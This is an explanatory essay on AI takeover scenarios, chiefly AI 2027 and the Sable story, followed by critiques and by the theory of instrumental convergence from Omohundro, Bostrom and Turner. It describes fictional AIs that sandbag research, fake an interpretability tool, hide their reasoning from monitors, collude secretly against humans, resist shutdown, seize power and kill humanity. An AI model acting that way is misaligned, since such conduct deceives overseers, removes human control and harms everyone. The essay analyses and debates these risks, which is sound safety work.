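# Superintelligent AI that covers the Earth with industry and kills the people in its way: the takeover scenario and its plausibility

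## What AI 2027 depicts

Some AI researchers think a sufficiently capable AI could cover the Earth with factories and power plants for its own purposes, and kill humanity in the process. Even if the AI did not hate people, they would die because they were in the way, much as animals die when a wood is cleared for building.

The best-known account of how this might happen is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story. It starts with the AI of mid-2025 and moves forward, a few months at a time at first and then month by month through 2027, to two alternative endings. In one, a single AI runs most of the world's industry by the end of 2029, and everyone is dead by the second half of 2030.

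### Terms

*AI 2027* defines superintelligence as an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A system that outdoes every mathematician and programmer but is mediocre at politics does not qualify. The definition covers only thinking. A superintelligence starts out with no hands, mines or factories, and a good part of the story is about how it gets them.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. Developers write down the behaviour they want (the fictional company in the story calls its document the Spec) and train the AI towards it, but they have no reliable way to check inside the finished network whether the training worked. Misalignment comes in degrees. In the story, Agent-2 mostly does as its makers intend, apart from some flattery. Agent-3 is dishonest about whatever its training could not verify, but it does not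 plot against the company. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from the company's, and it schemes. For readers who doubt that a machine can want or understand anything, AI 2027 suggests reading "understands" as "behaves as if it understands".

Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes two cases. It does not count an AI as misaligned if it obeys some group of people, even a bad group, and it does not count power as seized if the AI buys it from people in deals it then largely keeps. The second exclusion matters for *AI 2027* because people in the story hand over nearly everything voluntarily. They do so because the AI has deceived them about what it is, so the result is still a takeover.

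A takeover does not have to kill anyone. Disempowerment is the loss of human control over the future, and people may live through it, perhaps in comfort. Extinction is the death of every human, not just most of them. Redwood Research also counts people as dead if an AI copies their brains into a computer without their consent, unless they would accept the copying on reflection. This part of the definition matters for the race ending.

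### The authors and the two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario on 3 April 2025. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research and founded a policy group; Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. About a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that has interviewed Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance among the scenario's readers.

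The two endings of AI 2027 were written in different ways and don't have the same standing as forecasts. The team wrote the "race" ending, in which everybody dies, one period at a time, asking at each step what would most plausibly happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and the AIs themselves, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The "slowdown" ending came afterwards. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team assumed a tolerable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly lead there. In that version, the leading company spends its few months' lead on safety research, the research succeeds, and a small committee of people ends up in control of an obedient superintelligence. Kokotajlo describes this as humanity getting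 quite lucky. The team recommends neither path.

So the race ending is closer than the other ending to what the authors expected, given their premises. They also call much of the work guesswork and warn that their uncertainty grows sharply after 2026. The title suggests more confidence about the date than they had. Kokotajlo and Lifland note in *AI 2027* that 2027 was the single most likely year for AI that matches people across the board, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. In July 2026, Kokotajlo still thought the world was roughly on the depicted path, as he says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

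### From the laboratory to the government

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses AI to automate AI research, and by September 2027, 300,000 copies of its AI Agent-4 do research at about 50 times human speed. When OpenBrain's safety team adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some safety research, as if the undisturbed version had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. Other warning signs also suggest this, but none is proof. With DeepCent two months behind, a joint committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The story's two endings diverge at this vote.

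Some retraining removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Training has left Agent-4 with a jumble of goals, roughly to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Its job is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it has the same difficulty its makers had in giving a new mind chosen goals. It is also unsure which of its own drives are the real ones, so it postpones that question and builds Agent-5 around a simpler aim, making the world safe for Agent-4. In practice, that means gathering power and resources and removing threats.

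By November 2027, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 are running inside the company with a shared memory. AI 2027 deliberately gives it no hypnotic power of persuasion. Agent-5 gains influence as a lobbyist would, but more skilfully, by giving excellent advice, trading small favours, and making sure that reassuring evidence reaches the committee. Some of that evidence comes from a fake tool for reading the AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test and then wrongly reports that Agent-5's intentions are harmless. The race with China is another major reason Agent-5 gains power, since each grant of autonomy looks like a way to win. By December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military commanders consult Agent-5 directly, and nearly everyone who has access spends hours a day with it.

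AI 2027 gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a realistic chance of keeping control of their future, which places their disempowerment around the end of that year. Hardly anyone in the scenario notices. The mood is cheerful, the economy is booming, and politics is friendlier than it has been for years.

### The zones and the robots

In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and it begins to transform the economy. It also persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI tells officials in Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments respond by opening special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and the AI acts as central planner.

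Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI 2027 features robots because physical machinery helps with whatever anyone wants at that stage. The company wants revenue, the government wants to beat China, and a scheming AI wants the means to take over, so all of them can agree on a robot factory. This is one of the more persuasive features of the story, because nobody has to trick people into building machines they have their own reasons to build.

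At first, humans do much of the work in the zones. They come for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, telling each one where the parts go. The zones make some consumer goods and some weapons, but most of their output is more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 they produce a million new robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in size in about a year, and it doubles faster than that because it can also buy from the ordinary economy. AI 2027 bases these figures on the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, guessing that superintelligent managers could do it about five times as fast.

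### The bargain and the merger

Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, sees through Agent-5 from the start. It recognises the behaviour because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two AIs have different goals, but each would rather make a deal with the other than leave the decision to people, so they secretly agree to support each other's interests against humanity.

In 2029, the United States and China agree to end a frightening arms build-up. At the AIs' suggestion, they also agree to replace both national systems with one successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries and everyone else to flourish. The public sees a triumph of diplomacy, but the deal is a compromise between the two AIs. Consensus-1 inherits both AIs' goals and cares about neither country.

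The merger is meant to solve the old problem that two powers with no court above them cannot rely on each other's promises, because either can later break a paper treaty. The two AIs build the treaty into a new AI and give it control of everything they had. The merger happens in two stages.

First they jointly design Consensus-1, including its hardware, with the goal of carrying out the agreed compromise. This requires a reliable way to give an AI a chosen set of goals. The humans in the story never find one, but Agent-4 had to develop one to build Agent-5. The same method can give an AI the goal of upholding a treaty or following a company's rulebook.

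Then each side gradually replaces the AI on its own computers while the other side watches. If one side backs out when the job is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its rival's. Every further step makes betrayal harder. Secret reserves do not help much, because once Consensus-1 runs on most of a country's computers, it will search for any hidden datacentre that still runs the old system. The scheme looks weakest at the beginning, when a defector would have almost nothing to fight at home and only the ordinary fear of its rival holds it back. AI 2027 acknowledges that the replacement would be tricky and would need close monitoring by both sides.

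Consensus-1 serves Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, and Agent-5 exists to serve Agent-4. The world Consensus-1 eventually builds is therefore designed mostly to suit Agent-4, a research AI from September 2027. The Chinese side also has a share, which AI 2027 leaves vague because its authors did not think the details mattered.

### Why Consensus-1 waits

By late 2029 robots and factories crowd the existing zones, and governments open new ones around the world. The economy no longer needs ordinary people, but most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and everyone receives a luxurious basic income or does a job that serves no economic purpose. People know they would lose if the AIs turned on them, but each week that passes peacefully makes them a little more confident.

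In a note on Agent-5, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that it does not act as soon as it has won because by then it cares much more about reliability than speed. It would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources it could ever reach by starting to settle space a few years late, but if it moves too early and fails, people who still have nuclear weapons and more physical force than it has could stop it for good or delay it for a very long time. Consensus-1 has the same priorities and even less reason to hurry, since it gains more factories and drones every month, which improves its odds without it having to do anything alarming.

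A loyal superintelligence would also have spent 2029 curing diseases and building factories, so the people in the story can infer almost nothing about the AI's intentions from its good behaviour.

### 2030

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old and new zones and large parts of the ocean, leaving only the land where people live. Industry on this scale pollutes heavily, and its expansion would have met resistance a few years earlier. But trillions of dollars are at stake and Consensus-1 firmly controls governments and the media, so it gets permission when it asks to expand onto that land.

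For about three months, the AI builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In the middle of the year, it decides that people are too much of an impediment and kills almost everyone within hours, using a biological weapon it had already spread in secret. Drones find the few survivors in bunkers and submarines.

Robots then scan the brains of the dead and store the copies for study or possible revival. AI 2027 remarks in a note, with some irony, that arguably only a few people died. By Redwood Research's definition, the scans save hardly anyone, since nobody consented to them and few people would, on reflection, be content to be stored indefinitely.

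Afterwards the machines expand into space, and by 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material and made it into rings of satellites around the sun. Datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth's surface, doing what AI 2027 calls "enormously successful and impressive research". Living creatures, engineered to resemble humans about as closely as a corgi resembles a wolf, sit in something like offices and excitedly approve of the results. Agent-4 keeps them because its training rewarded it for impressing its evaluators, and part of it still likes the approval. The genomes of Earth's animals and plants are stored in an archive.

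### What people die for

The story gives the motive for the killing in one sentence. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* summarises it, roughly correctly, as making room for more solar panels and datacentres. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked Kokotajlo whether the killing was like a gardener getting rid of rabbits that made the carrots slightly harder to grow, and Kokotajlo said yes.

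Redwood Research separates three reasons an AI might kill people: killing can help it seize or keep power, it can be a by-product of industrial growth, or the AI can actively want people dead. In *AI 2027* the reason is industrial growth, and the killing is deliberate but not malicious. *AI 2027* compares Agent-4's concern for what humans want with most humans' concern for what insects want.

In AI 2027, Consensus-1 kills people in mid-2030 mainly because they occupy land and are a nuisance to build around. By then it has little need to defend itself and an excellent chance of success, because it runs the weapons, the factories and the flow of money, and has used its advice to capture the governments that might have organised a defence. Self-defence would have been a strong reason to attack in early 2028, when people could still have switched the AI off, but an attack then would have had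 a poor chance of success.

Such a slight reason explains the ending only if the AI's goals give people almost no weight, and the authors are less sure of this than the story suggests. In a note on Agent-4, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "quite plausible" that such an AI would care about human well-being to some extent. In another, they allow that if Earth were special to Agent-4, it could preserve the planet and get its raw material from Mercury and the asteroids. The machines in the story could therefore build around something they valued, and they stop building around people because they do not value them.

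### Four claims inside the story

AI 2027 contains at least four claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true. The narrative runs smoothly enough that readers can easily accept or reject it whole.

- Training gives some powerful AI goals that call for expansion without any obvious limit, and that leave people out.
- Automated industry can grow fast enough to fill the zones, much of the ocean and then the inhabited land, all within about two years of the first zones opening.
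- An AI in full control would rather kill people than work around them, whether by leaving them their cities, moving them somewhere else or simply putting up with the inconvenience.
- The AI could actually do it, which means winning people's trust, coming to terms with its rivals or beating them, and killing everyone before anybody could interfere.

The outcome changes in different ways depending on which of these claims is wrong. If industry grows much more slowly than AI 2027 depicts, people have decades to notice that something is wrong, and the AI takes longer to run out of empty land. If no AI ever develops goals of this kind, this kind of takeover doesn't happen. If the other claims hold but the AI is willing to tolerate people, the world of late 2029 continues, and people keep its cures and basic income but no human is in charge.

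## Other takeover scenarios and what a scenario can show

### How the authors worked

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their goal for *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy" and that they did not aim for any particular ending. They threw away one draft, a practice run built on a simpler model of how AI speeds up AI research.

The story rests on firmer evidence for 2025 and 2026, where the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From early 2027 the AIs in the story do much of the AI research themselves, so the trends accelerate. The authors dated each later advance by estimating how long human researchers would need for it, then shortening that time by their guess at how much AI would speed up the work. This takes the story from a superhuman programmer in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. They think the real pace could be up to about five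 times slower or faster, so the events of that year might take five years or ten weeks.

From October 2027 onward, AI 2027 is a guess at the strategy of AIs cleverer than the people who wrote it, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The zones, the merger and the killing all come after that point. AI 2027 describes them anyway, on the grounds that the project would lose much of its value if it said only that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

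Some of the story's detail came from tabletop exercises. Each game lasts four hours and has eight to fourteen players. It begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, this is the last period in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The team has run the game more than 30 times. Most games end in superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. In a few, a third world war breaks out. The race ending is one possible path, and someone who reads only the story can't see this wide range of outcomes.

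The best evidence that the team can forecast this way is a shorter scenario Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, he predicted AI models that reason in writing before they answer, American export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. He also got many things wrong. This is a good record for predicting a few years of technology, but it is much weaker evidence about how an AI nobody has built would behave after taking over.

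The reviewer of *AI 2027* for *Inference Magazine* expects very good coding agents soon, but still thought the scenario read like a "backwards rationalisation" of how runaway AI progress could happen. The reviewer also points out how much uncertainty the story hides. One forecaster's range for how long superhuman programmers would take to become cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years, but a story has to choose a date. The scenario's authors considered moving the plot back by about a year after a late change to their forecasts, but decided that the rewrite would take too long and change none of the implications.

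### Other takeover stories

Long before language models, D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) imagined rival powers' machines joining together, in its case an American and a Soviet computer. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025) is a more recent takeover story. The AI Futures Project cites it as an example of work good enough to earn the $2,500 the project offers for an alternative scenario.

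The story of Sable fills the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Only one AI matters in it, so there is no merger. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to test it on hard mathematics. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but chooses not to, to avoid attention. During the run, its thinking shifts into a form that Galvanic's monitors can't interpret. It also arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen the ones it wants its successors to have.

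Copies of Sable at customers' companies then steal the trained network and set up a hidden copy on 2,000 chips. Sable sabotages rival laboratories. When it can't reach all of them, it has a virus made that causes twelve kinds of cancer about a month after a mild cold. People need AI to design each patient's treatment and robots to replace dead workers, so they give Sable the world's chips and stop resisting automation. According to SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a tenth of humanity is dead six months after the outbreak.

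Sable puts off becoming superintelligent for three years because, like its makers, it can't build a better mind and be sure of that mind's goals. Once it solves this problem, it expands far faster than Consensus-1. It builds molecular factories that may double every hour, then so many fusion reactors that the main limit is getting rid of their heat. It lets the oceans boil to cool them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill people deliberately. If it didn't, the heat would kill them, solar collectors would destroy their crops, or panels around the sun would cut off the light.

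Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* for readability, disliked this story. He complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Sable's sudden leap depends on an invented technique that makes one AI much smarter the more chips it runs on. This technique produces exactly the abrupt danger that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and many others don't. Alexander thinks companies would give a misaligned AI control of the economy for ordinary business reasons, so the AI wouldn't need a plague.

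Alexander is comparing a rival's story with his own, but his complaint about the technique is fair. The plot may not need the technique. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that AI in Context, which made a video version, replaced it with many separate copies of an AI that reasons in text, much like a scaled-up version of current models.

Both stories have an AI that schemes, but one scenario in Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doesn't need one. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and they sort cases by who intended it: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or an AI. In their unintended case, robots become friends and colleagues, then legal persons, and from 2030 they do most of the world's work and most of its buying. People become a small minority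 of customers and voters. In one region after another, farming pays less than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

No AIs merge in this version, and no single AI is in charge. The physical result is still close to the race ending of *AI 2027*, with solar panels where people used to live or grow food. The machines in Critch and Tsimerman's story do kill some people, since they treat violent protesters as pests. The story also depends on a political failure, because payments large enough to feed everyone would prevent the starvation. *AI 2027* doesn't need that failure, since its people receive enough to live in luxury until the end.

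Critch and Tsimerman also describe a case in which AIs kill people intentionally. A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into giving it a stolen general-purpose AI, and the two announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Some people side with them, and a large part of humanity dies in the war that follows. The survivors live pleasantly until the machines can run an economy without people. Then the AIs harvest living things, including people, as fuel and building material for the next generation of AIs.

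A scenario from early 2026, developed with Kokotajlo and Lifland, reaches a very different ending by changing two of the main assumptions in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then joins forces with the Chinese AI in something like a company merger. Later it posts itself all over the internet and offers to help governments that fear being left behind, and more than a dozen of them begin to use it.

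By December 2027 the Chinese AI and its ally Agent-4 control many weapons, but they put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent. They therefore bargain with Elara-3, an American AI that actually serves its makers. The Chinese AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the Earth and the last quarter of space for the United States and its allies. The three AIs design a combined AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, and humanity survives and spreads to other stars. Consensus-1 protects people because one party to the bargain wants them alive and the other two would probably lose a war, whereas the combined AI in *AI 2027* kills people because neither of the AIs behind it cares about them. The scenario takes this branch partly because it was easier to model. If the deal had collapsed, the allies would have attempted a takeover and caused a world war.

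### What a detailed story can establish

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the race ending masterful at making a nightmare vivid, but dead on arrival as an analysis of what is likely. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a politically active young woman called Linda. Most people judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the description easier to believe even though it made it less likely to be true.

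A long scenario adds many such details. Suppose a story needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. A reader could reasonably accept every step, but the chance of all five happening is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the story as a whole is probably false.

Marcus's own estimate is much lower. He gives each of eight conditions a 5 per cent chance and treats them as independent, so the chance of the whole story is about four in a hundred billion. He calls the 5 per cent generous, but it now looks far too low for some of the conditions. One was that AI would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code.

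The steps are not independent either, because an AI clever enough to fool its monitors would also be better at winning officials' trust and running factories. If the first of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance, and each later step has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 65 per cent. Marcus's calculation also counts the story as false if any part of it comes late, although the same events would be just as deadly in the 2030s. Alexander makes a similar reply in the book review. Someone can combine enough doubts and delays to put the danger a century away, but Alexander finds it hard to do so without leaving at least a 5–10 per cent chance of the full disaster within a decade. Alexander offers that figure as a judgement and doesn't derive it.

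*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, accepts the psychological part of the objection. It warns that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and that writing a scenario can have this effect on the writers themselves. It is also awkward to write in a story that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell which parts the writers are sure of or which parts the ending needs.

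The team defends scenarios as a test of whether an idea is coherent, because the writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each government, company or AI is acting in its own interests. For example, the team was writing the scenario that became *AI 2040* (July 2026), which describes what it thinks the American government should do and is its recommended alternative to both endings of *AI 2027*. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman programmer, but realised that neither country could properly check the other's compliance because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. The team added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to build that technology, and changed its real policy priorities too.

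A coherent takeover scenario is a reason not to dismiss takeover as impossible, but it doesn't establish much about how probable takeover is. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client can reject a builder who has no workable blueprint, but having one isn't enough to win the contract.

Writing several scenarios makes readers less likely to fixate on one. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures, which officials can use to test their policies. A single scenario can mislead even when it is chosen as the most likely one, as MIRI explains in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. History includes strange events that disrupt plans, so a scenario without any is unrealistic, but adding any particular one makes the scenario even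 less likely. Because many such events would cause delays, MIRI expected *AI 2027* to look too fast in hindsight.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that any one path soon becomes very unlikely, but they answer in the online *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "many paths lead to the same destination". If ten different stories each have a 4 per cent chance and at most one can come true, the chance that one of them does is 40 per cent. The book compares this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program so much stronger than any human that anybody can predict it will win without being able to predict its moves.

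The comparison works for chess because everyone knows Stockfish is built to win. The takeover stories assume that a powerful AI would also be trying to beat people. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory and parables instead of evidence, and that one of their book's three parts is entirely the Sable story.

The takeover scenarios describe quite different routes to human extinction, including a secret treaty between AIs, an engineered plague and the falling profits of farming. In the 2026 scenario, however, people survive. The scenarios were also not written independently. Consensus-1 in the 2026 scenario comes from *AI 2027*, and Critch and Tsimerman list *AI 2027* among earlier work on the subject.

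The routes also share some steps. All the extinction routes, except the one in which people starve because farming doesn't pay, require an AI that acquires its own goals and gives people little or no weight. If the chance of such an AI is 50 per cent, the chance of extinction by these routes can't exceed 50 per cent, however many there are. Adding routes can only make it more likely that such an AI, once it exists, finds a way to succeed.

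## Why an AI might come to want expansion and power

The usual argument for expecting an AI to want expansion and power came well before modern language models. Philosophers and computer scientists argued that a capable AI acting sensibly on almost any goal would have reasons to stay in operation and gather resources, even if nobody asked it to. *AI 2027* relies more on a newer argument about which goals an AI would actually get, in which a company's own training methods teach it to value knowledge and power for their own sake.

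### Omohundro's chess robot

In a 2008 talk to AI researchers, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources unless its designers were very careful. He said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The paper behind the talk, *The basic AI drives* (2008), argues that giving an AI system harmless goals is not enough to make it harmless.

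Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. Suppose a robot's goal is to play good chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has reason to prevent that. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he adds that it could use money for chess books and tutors. Copies of itself would protect it against accidents, especially if they were far apart. A better algorithm would improve every future game, so the robot has reason to rewrite itself, but carefully, because a mistake that changed its goal would spoil those games.

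Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands why a robot would resist being turned off and can explain it to his friends, while very smart adults keep arguing against it. The nephew is right about the logic. A more reasonable objection is that real machines may not resemble the robot.

Ordinary chess programs don't resist being switched off. Stockfish searches only through board positions, which don't include its power supply. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot knows about the world it runs in, including its plug, and its goal is to win games in that world. If its goal were only to raise an internal count of games won, it could raise the count directly without playing, much as laboratory rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button and refused food. So the argument for power-seeking assumes an agent that understands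 its own situation and cares about something outside itself.

Omohundro also expects such agents to become more single-minded as they improve. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste petrol, and other people can exploit the inconsistency. An AI that can rewrite itself has reason to remove such loops. If it removed them all, a theorem in economics implies that it would behave as if it were maximising the average value of a single score. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure that an AI would go that far. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit it loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and consistency takes effort. The disagreement matters because an agent with several goals that hold each other back is much harder to predict than a maximiser.

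### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which it wants as a means to something else. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and one whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

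An AI could be brilliant in Bostrom's sense and still not see that what it was doing was pointless, though many people expect that it would. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning his life around that preference. Similarly, there might be moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, and an AI might still be extremely capable without understanding them.

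The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 12*, accuses people who fear AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker points out that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom could agree, since this is nearly the orthogonality thesis. He worries that an AI with no desire to dominate might still gather power because power would help it achieve its goal, even if that goal were counting grains of sand.

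The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals an AI could have, so it doesn't establish how likely a real AI is to have any of them. In 2012, Bostrom guessed that an AI devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That guess makes sense if a programmer writes the goal into the code, but it is less convincing for today's systems. Their developers can't write in either goal, and a network trained on human writing already has a fair grasp of human concepts, including moral ones. The network's goals may not reflect those concepts, but training can at least build on them.

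### The same means for different ends

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge, which an agent doesn't need in order to pursue these means, just as most people file tax returns to avoid trouble and not because they feel an urge to.

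Each of the five instrumental goals applies only under certain conditions. Survival helps an agent whose goal concerns the future, but a program that can be copied may not care whether any particular copy survives. It has more reason to protect the goal itself, since a successor with a different goal would act differently. Bostrom allows exceptions to this too. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect the change, so that they would be willing to make deals with it. The treaty built into Consensus-1 is an elaborate version of this.

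An AI might cover the prairies with solar panels because it wanted more energy. Bostrom thinks that even an AI with no one to impress would have reason to keep acquiring resources after it had enough computers to run on. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it could use, such as faster computers, backup systems or defences. It could also expand into space easily, because a single self-reproducing spacecraft could start settling much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the stars' resources to work out better plans for the planet and to protect it.

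None of this requires any ill will towards people. Bostrom observes in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an AI and are certainly physical resources. Popular versions of his prediction often leave out its limits. An agent without easy ways to acquire resources may find expansion a waste of effort, and rivals complicate the reasoning in ways he admits nobody fully understands. He thinks we can predict that the AI will pursue these means, but the particular steps it takes could surprise everyone.

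### Infrastructure profusion and modest goals

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called it infrastructure profusion when an AI turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal. John Danaher, summarising the argument for the technology-ethics institute IEET, describes it as building a disproportionately large infrastructure for a goal that looked simple or benign. The famous example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Another is an AI that wants to maximise its own reward signal and seizes whatever it can to keep the signal high and safe.

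Bostrom argues that an AI might not stop even if its designers asked for a million paperclips instead of as many as possible. He reasons that a sensible AI would never be completely certain it had made a million, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. It could always make a few more, or build a bigger computer to look for mistakes it hadn't thought of. His 2012 paper describes the same problem with an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps testing them.

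This reply depends heavily on how much the AI loses by checking. Suppose the AI gives success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, and is already 99.9999 per cent sure that it has succeeded. Turning a mountain range into computers would raise that to 99.99999 per cent, a gain of 0.0000009. If using the mountains has no downside for the AI, it should take them. If its goal also includes a penalty of one hundred-thousandth for disturbing a mountain range, it should leave them alone. In Bostrom's footnote, the AI likewise keeps testing only if doing so has no relevant downside and it has nothing better to do.

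So a modest goal is dangerous when it is the only thing the AI cares about. Almost any competing concern would outweigh such tiny gains, although designers would still have to make the concern cover the right things. For example, an AI penalised for disturbing mountains might use the seabed instead. Designers could also tell the AI to stop once it was 95 per cent sure it had met its goal, but Bostrom answers that it might not reach 95 per cent by a method people would consider normal. Danaher doesn't know what to make of this exchange, because Bostrom can always think of another possibility and nobody has a good standard for deciding which possibilities to take seriously.

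An AI's reasons to expand also depend on how soon it wants results. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. Suppose a robot economy doubles in a year, and an AI values a result half as much with each month of delay. After twelve months there are twice as many factories, but each is worth 1/4,096 of what a factory is worth today, so the AI has no reason to build them. If results lose only 10 per cent of their value each year, the doubled factories are worth 1.8 times the original ones, and the AI gains by waiting.

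A patient AI might never have a reason to stop expanding. Bostrom considers whether an AI that discounts the future would eventually find further expansion not worthwhile. A spacecraft launched in 100 million years is worth almost nothing to such an AI today, but so are the resources needed to launch it. If the launch would be worth more than those resources when the time comes, it is still worth more after both are discounted.

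### The Riemann hypothesis

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested what became a standard example. An AI given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about prime numbers that Sable declined to settle, might turn the whole Earth into supercomputers to help find a proof. In Bostrom's version, the AI converts the solar system into matter arranged for computation.

Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. A proof came in November 2026 with the help of AI, and it did not require an AI to take over any part of the Earth.

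This is a fair point against anyone who thought that giving a powerful AI a hard mathematical problem was enough to cause a catastrophe. Evidently an AI can help solve the problem in Minsky's example without treating the planet as raw material. People can now get superhuman work out of AI models on problems with clear answers, and these models don't appear to be agents that treat everything else as a means to one overriding aim.

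It is much weaker evidence against the argument itself. Minsky's AI cares only about settling the hypothesis, whatever that takes and however long. A company trains its models on many tasks and expects an answer within limited computing time, so a model can help find a proof without caring only about that proof. No AI in 2026 could have converted the Earth into computers, either, and a system that would have done so if it could, but knew that it couldn't, would also have worked on the mathematics. The proof also turned out not to need a planet's worth of computers, so even Minsky's AI might have found it without converting the Earth, at least until it began to worry about errors in the proof.

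### A theorem about keeping options open

Instrumental convergence was an informal argument until Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a standard mathematical model of decisions, in which an agent moves between states of the world and each state carries a reward. They asked what the best course of action would be under most of the possible ways to assign those rewards.

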